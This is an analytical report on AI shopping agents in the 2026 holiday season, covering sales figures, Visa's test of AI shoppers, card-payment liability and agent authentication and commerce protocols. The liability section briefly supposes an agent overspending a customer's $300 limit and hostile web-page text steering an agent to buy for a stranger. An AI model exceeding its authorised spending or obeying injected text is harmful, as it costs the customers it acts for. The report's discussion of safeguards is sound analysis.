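Americans spent $48.6 billion online during Cyber Week, the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe sells software that tracks visits to retailers' websites.

| Days in 2026 | US online spending | Growth on 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving, 26 November | $7.1 billion | 10.4% |
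| Black Friday, 27 November | $13.1 billion | 11.1% |
| Weekend, 28–29 November | $12.8 billion | 8.8% |
| Cyber Monday, 30 November | $15.6 billion | 9.5% |
| Cyber Week in total | $48.6 billion | 9.9% |

These totals cover all online shopping, with or without AI. Adobe separately counts AI-referred visits, which begin when a person clicks a link in a chatbot or an AI browser. Compared with a year earlier, these visits rose 91% on Cyber Monday and about doubled on Thanksgiving, 凤凰网 reports. An order that Muse places by itself should not show up in this count, because nobody clicks a link to reach the store.

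AI-referred visits are growing more slowly than before. Adobe counted 14.7 times as many on Cyber Monday as in 2024 (a 1,373% increase). They roughly doubled in the past year, so they must have grown almost eightfold the year before. *Adobe puts US online holiday spend at $275.1 billion, up 6.7%* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Adobe had forecast a 130% rise for the season. Cyber Monday's increase was smaller, though one day doesn't settle the result for the whole season. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, recorded a 123% rise in AI-referred traffic, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026).

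On Cyber Monday these visitors were 72% more likely to buy than others, and each visit brought in 103% more revenue, so their average order was about 18% larger (2.03 divided by 1.72). Like Amazon's figures for its own assistant, these don't show that AI persuaded anyone to spend more.

The consulting firm Bain found in November that less than 1% of retailers' web traffic came from AI assistants, Wahba reports. If that share were a full 1% and each visit brought in twice the usual revenue, AI referrals would account for about 2% of online sales, or roughly $310 million on Cyber Monday. This is a rough ceiling, because Bain and Adobe may be measuring different websites.

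Salesforce had made a much larger forecast, that AI would "drive" $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in global Cyber Week spending, or 21%. A figure that high only makes sense if it includes sales that AI only assisted, such as when a store's own assistant answered a question about sizes, so it isn't a forecast of what agents would buy.

### Orders that agents placed themselves

Bain estimates that agents complete 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, accounting for 0.2% of their total value. 凤凰网 reported both figures without naming Bain, and its wording could suggest they came from Adobe. If the 0.2% share also applied to the United States during Cyber Week, agents bought about $97 million of the $48.6 billion total.

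*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments over the same days of 2025, so agents' share was about 0.05%, a quarter of what Bain's estimate would suggest. Stripe's total includes many payments unrelated to shops, such as software subscriptions, which lowers the percentage, and its count of agent orders may miss some agents that pay with an ordinary card number.

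Stripe's count casts some doubt on the largest estimate of Muse's sales. Assuming one purchase per shopper, Meta's October figures (10 million users, about a quarter of them shopping, about $200 a purchase) imply roughly $500 million in six weeks, or $48 million every four days. That is more than twice what Stripe recorded for all agents on four of the busiest shopping days of the year. Some Muse orders go through other payment companies, which may explain part of the gap. But Meta may count people as shopping when they only ask Muse to find something, which would make $500 million too high.

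Brian Stempeck, whose start-up Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth of agent shopping "definitely disappointing". Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, replied in effect that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to come back. Stripe earns money when agents pay through it, so it has a reason to be optimistic, but Tedeschi's point about timing is fair.

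Blocking also reduced the numbers. Amazon and many other well-known stores did not let agents complete purchases, so the holiday figures cover only stores that did. But most shoppers had not asked an agent to buy anything, and even if opening every store to agents had doubled their orders, they would have placed fewer than one in 100 of all orders.

### What "197 times" means

Forter, a company that checks online orders for fraud, reported by far the largest growth. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) puts agentic orders in Cyber Week at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. This figure excludes AI-referred sales.

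The multiple is so large mainly because agents placed so few orders in 2025. The total value of the orders Forter approved grew by 19% in the year. If the number of orders on its network grew at the same rate, and agents placed 0.4% of them in 2026, in line with Bain's worldwide estimate, then agents placed only about one in 40,000 in 2025. Muse and Grok Bot, which did not exist in 2025, accounted for 53% and 19% of agentic orders in the week to 29 November 2026, while ChatGPT accounted for 18%.

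Agentic orders on Forter's network rose 16-fold between the start of September and the end of November. But Forter can only count the agents it recognises. It first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, almost two weeks after Muse launched, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

Forter's data also show that in the week of 7 September, only 15% of agentic orders went through stores' own web pages, while the rest went through commerce protocols. By the week of 23 November, the web page share had risen to 80%. Muse and Grok Bot both shop through web pages, the route that Amazon blocked. The blocks therefore affected the fastest-growing part of a small trade.

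Shopify reports a much smaller rise, 3.3-fold rather than 197-fold, and the two figures can hardly describe the same thing. Shopify may be including sales that began in a chatbot and ended with a person paying, which were already common in 2025. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that nobody has put a dollar value on the sales behind Shopify's claim.

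Companies use the term "agentic commerce" loosely. Michael Bender, the chief executive of Kohl's, said in October that it was still small but attracted shoppers who spent more than average. But Kohl's doesn't let agents complete purchases on its site, so he was presumably talking about people who arrived with an AI assistant's help.

### Do agents place small orders or large ones?

Bain's and Forter's figures seem to conflict over the size of an agent's order. Bain's figures put agents at 0.4% of transactions but only 0.2% of the value, so their average order would be worth half the overall average. Forter reports an average agentic order of $218 in the peak season, 2.2 times the $98 average for direct purchases.

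If Bain's share of transactions is combined with Forter's prices, 1,000 orders would include four agentic orders at $218, totaling $872, and 996 direct ones at $98, totaling $97,608. Agents would then have 0.9% of the value, more than four times Bain's 0.2%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if Bain's figures were really 0.35% of transactions and 0.25% of value, the average agentic order would still be worth less than the overall average.

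Bain's and Forter's figures could both be right, because the two companies may be looking at different countries. Bain's estimate is for the whole world, and 凤凰网 notes that Chinese platforms mostly use AI assistants built into their own apps. If people use those assistants for cheap, frequent purchases such as lunch, the average would be much lower. For example, nine orders of $30 for every one of $218 would bring the average down to about $49, half of Forter's $98.

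Forter's average also depends on its mix of merchants. Over the 90 days to 29 November, agents on its network spent an average of $509 on travel, $249 on physical goods, $132 on digital goods and $119 on food delivery. A network with more airlines and fewer restaurants would have a higher average. A few expensive orders also raise the average considerably. About 72% of agentic orders were under $200, but the 4% above $1,000 accounted for at least $40 of the 90-day average of $237.

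A third possible explanation is how Bain defines agentic commerce. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that Bain counts transactions that agents "initiate, influence or complete", including agents run by the retailers themselves. That could include many small purchases in which a store's assistant only helped. But such a broad definition should also produce a share well above 0.4%, so it probably doesn't explain much unless Bain used a narrower one for this estimate.

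Forter's figure is probably the better guide for American stores. Meta's average of about $200 is close to the $229 that Forter found for Muse over the 90 days.

### How often does an agent choose badly?

The payments company Visa published a test of AI shoppers on 5 November (Visa, 2026). Visa gave 22 AI models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 990 runs.

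The customer in each task left important details unsaid. In one, the customer wanted a new television, mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended and said they had a membership with a supplier. The model had to ask questions to find out the budget, which video formats the television needed to support and whether it had to be good for games. A model passed only if it uncovered every requirement and then chose a suitable product, or decided not to buy if there was none.

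Models failed 42.8% of the runs, or about 424, and still bought something in 54% of those failures. That is about 229 runs, or 23% of the total (0.428 × 0.54 = 0.23). Some of these purchases may still have suited the customer, because Visa's category includes runs in which the model failed to discover all the requirements but could have picked a suitable product by luck. So 23% is an upper limit on the share of runs that ended with an unsuitable product.

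Visa's Taiwanese announcement a week later gave slightly different results. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reports that 43.4% of runs failed and that 53% of those failures ended in a purchase. Failed runs that ended in a purchase therefore still made up 23% of all runs.

The models' pass rates ranged from 28.9% to 82.2% of runs. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Gemini and Muse scored highest. Visa describes what it tested as AI models, so "Muse" here probably means Meta's model family and not the personal agent, which adds a browser, permissions and a payment system. Asking questions seems to have helped. The five models that found out the most about the customer passed 70.2% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the five that found out the least.

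The same model often passed a task once and failed it the next time. Models passed all three attempts in only 34.2% of cases. That figure would be 19% if each attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, and 57.2% if models always repeated their first result. An agent that buys the right television for one customer may therefore buy the wrong one for the next.

None of the runs involved a real payment. A "purchase" in this test is only the model's decision to buy, and Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later. Visa also chose tasks with hidden requirements, which are harder than reordering toilet paper. A real user may catch a mistake when asked to approve the order, but a real agent also has to deal with blocks, confusing web pages and hostile text. The 23% indicates a risk in difficult purchases and is not the error rate for everything agents buy.

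The same two percentages appear by coincidence in Visa's surveys, which found that 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle payments for them. The 23% comes from an index Visa published in September, before the test, so the models' poor results can't have caused the distrust. Visa sells services meant to make agents' payments more trustworthy, so it benefits if the problem looks serious but solvable. Still, the small number of orders placed through agents is consistent with the survey.

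### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

American law on card payments dates largely from the 1970s and was written for people who lose cards or lend them to someone. How it applies to an AI agent depends on what went wrong. The earlier example of the customer who asks for a folding pushchair under $300 can illustrate this.

The agent might buy one for $280 that doesn't fit in the customer's car, because it never asked about the car. Visa tested for this kind of mistake. The Fair Credit Billing Act lets credit card customers dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that the store did not deliver as agreed. But the store would have sent exactly what the agent ordered, so the customer would have a weak case. Their best option would be to return it under the store's ordinary returns policy.

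Suppose the agent ignores the $300 limit and spends $900. The Truth in Lending Act caps a customer's liability for "unauthorized use" of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The customer can argue that the agent had authority to spend only $300. The card company can reply that the agent had apparent authority because the customer gave it the card, and that the customer benefited by getting the pushchair. The card company probably has the better argument, at least until the customer returns the pushchair.

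A customer has a stronger claim if hostile text on a web page makes the agent order something for a stranger, because the customer never wanted the purchase and gets nothing from it. Under the less generous rules for debit cards, a payment generally isn't unauthorized if the customer gave the card or access code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that this covers an agent with the customer's card details. The customer could answer that the attacker made the payment and that nobody gave the attacker the card or code.

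All these rules refer to a "person", and an agent isn't one. The appeal court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated Comet's Assistant as the customer's tool. That ruling concerned anti-hacking law and isn't binding in disputes over card payments. But if judges took the same view of payments, an agent's order would be the customer's own order and hard to call unauthorized. Customers could then be responsible for what their agents buy, under the same reasoning that helps them send agents into stores.

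Best Buy's terms state that it is not responsible for digital agents' errors, 凤凰网 reports, although Best Buy is one of Meta's retail partners. The disclaimer is reasonable for a mistake the store had no part in, such as choosing the wrong size of television, but less reasonable if the agent relied on a false description on Best Buy's website. A store's terms also can't remove the customer's legal right to dispute a charge with the card company. If the customer wins a dispute over an online order, the card company will often take the money back from the store.

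American Express, by contrast, plans to protect customers from mistaken charges when a registered agent makes an eligible purchase. How much this helps customers depends on which agents register and what counts as a mistake. If an agent buys two pushchairs instead of one, the mistake is clear, but it is harder to say whether buying a pushchair that is awkward to fold is a mistake or only a disappointment. Registration should at least let American Express identify which agent placed the order, and the protection gives agents' makers a reason to register.

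Customers have less protection elsewhere. Musk promised to cover Grok Bot's mistakes, but only in a post on X, and JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have warned customers that they may be responsible for what their agents do. To help prevent mistakes, OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" in November that lets agents pay through American Express, Visa and Mastercard within limits the customer sets, according to Wahba. A firm limit would stop the $900 purchase but not the $280 one.

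For ordinary mistakes, returns matter more than liability law. Suppose agents got 23% of their orders wrong, the upper limit from Visa's difficult tasks, and the average order cost $218. If nobody could return anything, unwanted goods would cost up to $50 per order, averaged over all orders. If customers could return everything for $15 each time, mistakes would cost about $3.45 per order. An agent's maker that charged stores 3%, or $6.54 per order, could afford to pay for the returns but not for the unwanted goods.

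Any guarantee also requires evidence of what the customer asked for. Neither the store nor the card company sees the instruction. Meta keeps Muse's log of its actions, but it would have an interest in the outcome if it were paying. A customer who says "I told it $300" may need a saved copy of the conversation to prove it.

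## What would let agents and stores work together?

Most of the technology that agents and stores need to work together already exists. An agent can prove which company runs it, use a customer's store account without receiving the password, and pay without receiving the card number. The companies have made less progress on who should pay whom, and no technical standard requires a store to let an agent in.

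### Proving which agent is visiting

Any program can put any name in its user agent string, so a store that admitted "Muse" by name would also admit a thief's bot using that name. Network addresses are better evidence, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, which makes it hard to tell whose traffic is coming from an address. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is developing a method called Web Bot Auth that uses cryptographic signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, sets out the current draft.

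If Meta adopted the method for Muse, it would create a pair of matching keys, keep one secret and publish the other at a web address it controls. Each time Muse asked a store for a page, it would sign the request with the secret key and include the address of the public one. The store would fetch the public key and use it to check the signature. A valid signature would show that the request came from someone holding Meta's secret key. Depending on its own policy, the store could then let Muse buy, let it only browse, limit how many pages it opens, or turn it away. This would work even if the two companies had never dealt with each other.

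The signature expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Until it expires, someone who intercepted a request could reuse its signature at the same store, unless Muse had tied it to a single page. The draft also doesn't require the signature to cover the contents of a form, so a signed order wouldn't necessarily prove what Muse had ordered.

Meunier and Major say that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is harmless or has anyone's authorization. A criminal can publish a key too, and can move to a new web address once stores block the old one. A store therefore has to keep its own record of which signers behave well, or rely on someone else's list.

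Visa offers such a list through its Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025. Visa vets each agent and gives it a key, which the agent uses to sign its requests to stores, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking this signature as the merchant's primary task. The agent can also include in the signed message its intention to look up or buy a particular product, Visa says. That could help a store distinguish an agent comparing pushchairs from a price scraper, although the store has to take the stated intention on trust. Mastercard and American Express are building on Web Bot Auth as well, according to Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication. The vetting helps stores, but it means a small agent maker may need a card company's approval before any store will consider its agent.

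Agents that identify themselves are easier to block, so their makers would have more reason to sign their agents' requests if stores offered something in return, such as fewer Captchas. Amazon has at least taken part in the technical work. Its employee Kirazci co-wrote a companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), which defines a public card on which an agent's maker states the agent's identity, purpose and expected traffic.

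### Proving what the customer allowed

A signature identifies the agent's maker, but the store also needs to know that the customer let the agent into their account. A password is poor evidence of that, because a thief may have it too.

Account linking lets an agent use a customer's store account without the password. The customer signs in on the store's page and approves what the agent may do. The store then gives the agent an access token, a code that works in place of the password but only for those permissions. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), launched by Google and several retailers, does this with OAuth, a widely used standard. An example in its specification has separate permissions for reading orders and for managing them, so a customer could let an agent see which toilet paper they bought last time without letting it change an order.

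An account link doesn't show that the customer wanted a particular purchase. UCP addresses this with an extension that connects it to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose first version covers credit and debit cards. The extension uses "mandates", which are signed records of what the customer authorised. With a mandate for a pushchair under $300, a store could refuse a $900 order before shipping anything, and in a dispute the customer would have better evidence than a saved conversation. But a mandate can only contain the limits a customer thought to set, so it wouldn't help someone who forgot to mention that the pushchair had to fit in their car.

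### Paying without handing over the card

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works with Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, and was at first available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US.

The customer adds a card once. When the agent is ready to buy the pushchair, Wallet shows the customer the item, the total and the card, and the customer approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The network charges the real card, but neither the agent nor the store sees its details. Customers keep the card's rewards and its protections in eligible disputes.

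A thief who broke into the conversation with the agent therefore wouldn't find the real card number, as they would if the customer had typed it in. The scan also stops an agent misled by hostile text from approving its own purchase, though a customer in a hurry might still approve it.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet to hide the card from agents and require a security check for every purchase. Muse could already pay with a one-time number through Link, so the security check is the main addition. Each approval also records what the customer agreed to buy. That record would show whether they accepted a $280 pushchair, but not whether they had asked for one that folds small enough.

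OpenAI expects that customers will eventually set limits on spending, product categories or time periods and let the agent buy within them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Wahba described spending limits as if Wallet already had them, but at launch the customer had to approve each purchase. Standing limits would make the agent more convenient but would remove that approval, which is the most effective check against mistakes.

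A store can take the token through its existing checkout, but its fraud system may still refuse the order (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI therefore asks stores, in a published guide, to recognise Web Bot Auth signatures.

### Two protocols for placing an order

Signatures and tokens can make an agent safer on a store's ordinary web pages. A commerce protocol replaces those pages with an exchange of data. The two main protocols are UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025. Under both, the store remains the "merchant of record", the seller that takes the payment and is named on the card statement.

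| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Original backers | OpenAI and Stripe | Google, Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart |
| What the store controls | Products, presentation and delivery; it can decline any agent or order | Which functions it offers and its own sales rules; it can embed its own checkout |
| Who handles payment | The store, through a compatible payment company | The store, through the payment services it lists |
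| Who admits stores | Each agent maker; stores apply to join ChatGPT | Google selects the stores for its own service |
| Share of agentic orders on Forter's network, 23–29 November 2026 | 18%, through ChatGPT | 2%, through Google |

*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an agent can place an order without having to find a button or read a screenshot. The store publishes a file at a standard address on its website, listing what agents can do there and which payment services it accepts. The agent sends the address of its own file with every request, and the two sides use only the functions both support. In Google's demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet from a flower shop and applies a discount code, and the shop returns a new total of $31.50.

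Kohl's could use such a file to offer its catalogue but leave out checkout, showing agents in advance that they couldn't buy there. That would be clearer than eBay's erratic treatment of Muse.

ACP gives stores a similar choice. They can accept or decline transactions "on a per agent, per transaction, or custom logic basis", according to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website. The agent's company passes on a single-use payment token with set limits (Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*). The store then charges the customer and handles refunds and disputed charges (OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*). The store therefore keeps control over the sale, but it also has to do much of the work when an agent orders the wrong thing.

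Adoption is hard to measure. Eco, a payments company, says that only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used ChatGPT's Instant Checkout before OpenAI retired it, although ACP continued. In September 2026 Rijo put UCP's adoption at "just 26 sites". That seems to conflict with Hunt's finding that Shopify stores are ready for agents by default, but the count may cover only a sample of sites or use a stricter test of readiness. UCP has more backers than ACP. However, a fifth of agentic orders on Forter's network used a protocol in the week of Black Friday, and most of those went through ACP.

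Neither protocol guarantees a store any customers, because the companies that run shopping agents can also refuse a connection. A store that adopts ACP still has to apply to appear in ChatGPT. US merchants can choose how much of UCP to use with Google only after Google selects them, and merchants in Canada and Australia have to wait until 2027, according to *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* (Rijo, 2026).

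### Who would pay whom?

Shops are used to paying for new customers, so a commission to the agent's maker is the obvious arrangement, and Meta plans to charge one. OpenAI is taking no cut of Wallet purchases for now, Constantin reports. A commission is easy to justify when an agent finds a good pushchair at a shop the customer had never heard of, but harder when the customer asked for Amazon by name, since Amazon already had that customer. Commissions may also lead an agent to favour the stores that pay most, unless its maker charges every store the same rate.

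Amazon's talks with Meta suggest that an agent's owner could also pay the store. In the earlier pushchair example, the seller spent $20 on sponsored clicks. If Meta had to make up that amount, the order would cost it more than twice the $9 it could earn from a 3% commission at another store. But many sales don't start with a sponsored click. If one in four did, Amazon would lose an average of $5 per pushchair, which would be much easier to bargain over. Amazon doesn't publish the real proportion, so Meta would have trouble judging whether a price was fair.

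The companies could instead put advertisements inside the agent and share the income. For example, Amazon's sellers might pay for a labeled advertisement beside Muse's shortlist. Amazon would keep some of its advertising revenue, but customers use an agent partly to avoid paid listings. Customers would have less reason to trust Muse if the advertisements influenced its recommendations, and sellers would probably pay less for advertisements that didn't.

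Data could also be part of a deal between agents and stores. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) reports that Google's new shopping cart will change how advertisements reach shoppers and where the data is kept. When someone leaves a pushchair in a store's own basket without buying it, the store can advertise it to them later. If the basket is at Google, Google presumably learns that the shopper didn't buy the pushchair, and the store may not. The Universal Commerce Protocol website promises stores "full ownership of customer relationships", which is easier to deliver for a completed sale than for the browsing before it.

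An agent could give some of that information back by telling the store what the customer searched for and rejected. Amazon would find this valuable, but customers should be able to refuse to share it because the information is about them.

A store can also charge for access, as Yelp does, but Meta can afford a flat fee much more easily than a start-up can. If many stores charged one, shoppers might have to choose among a few large companies' agents.

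### What would remain of the dispute over Muse

Meta could probably sign Muse's requests without much difficulty, because Muse browses from Meta's machines, where Meta can guard the secret key. Signing would be harder for an agent like Comet, which runs on the customer's computer, where someone could copy the key. Signed requests would address Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself, and they would be better evidence of identity than the name Amazon's terms require in the user agent string.

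A payment token would do less to address the complaint about credentials, which concerns Amazon passwords. An access token would help much more, because Meta would no longer need the password and Amazon would decide which parts of the account Muse could reach. But only Amazon can issue access tokens for its accounts, so Meta can't fix this alone.

Amazon and Meta already have a place to work on a connection, the technical council of the Universal Commerce Protocol. Both joined on 24 April 2026, according to the protocol's press release (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026). Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) described Amazon's arrival as a possible sign of a shift in its AI strategy, but Amazon blocked Muse less than five months later.

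Amazon's membership and the block are compatible, because helping to write a standard doesn't commit a company to using it with everyone. Amazon may have joined to keep Google from shaping the rules without it. Similarly, Handa (2026), in slides about UCP, lists Booking.com as a supporter, yet the company apparently refuses outside agents. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Meta as one of ACP's maintainers as well. If that is right, Meta has helped to run both protocols while its own agent shops mainly through web pages, probably because most stores Meta wants it to reach have no protocol connection.

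Even if Muse signed every request, used an access token and paid safely, Amazon could still refuse it, because Web Bot Auth and both commerce protocols leave that decision to the store. Amazon's objection about consent would remain, as would Jassy's demand for a "fair exchange of value". But these measures would make the block harder to defend on security grounds, so Amazon would have to rely more openly on its commercial reasons.

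### Should the customer's permission be enough?

Some people think an agent doesn't need the store's permission. On their view, a customer who may buy a pushchair may also choose the software that buys it. Shoppers don't ask a store to approve their browser or password manager, and Perplexity compared Comet's assistant to Safari for this reason. Wu's proposed presumption of authorization would give the idea legal force. Forter's advice to stores is similar in practice. The company recommends judging the identity and intent behind each order instead of blocking agents along with other bots. Forter sells that kind of judgement, but the advice is sensible for a store that wants the sale.

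There is also a strong practical case for this view. Rijo gives the example of 50 shopping services and 50 retailers, which would need 2,500 separate connections without a common protocol. With one, each company builds only its own side, so there are 100 systems to build. But if every store can insist on its own deal with every agent maker, there are still 2,500 agreements to negotiate. Meta and Amazon can afford the lawyers for this, but a start-up with a better agent probably can't. A dominant store could also refuse deals to protect its own agent from competition.

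Stores can reply that an agent is more than a faster browser, because its maker may earn money from the visit, keep what the agent reads and act for millions of people at once. One shopper is unlikely to tie up stock for hours, as Muse did at The RealReal. A store can also set rules for human customers, such as a limit of two items per person, so a customer's permission has never been unlimited.

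This reply is a better argument for setting rules for agents than for letting a store veto each one. A store could publish conditions that any agent could meet, such as signing its requests, using an access token, keeping page views reasonable and getting the customer's approval before paying. An agent that met them could shop without a separate deal, and the store could still exclude one that broke them. This would deal with most of the security problems and give small agent makers a fair chance. It wouldn't replace Amazon's lost advertising revenue, so Amazon would have little reason to adopt such rules voluntarily unless it could also charge for access or feared losing customers to stores that allowed agents.
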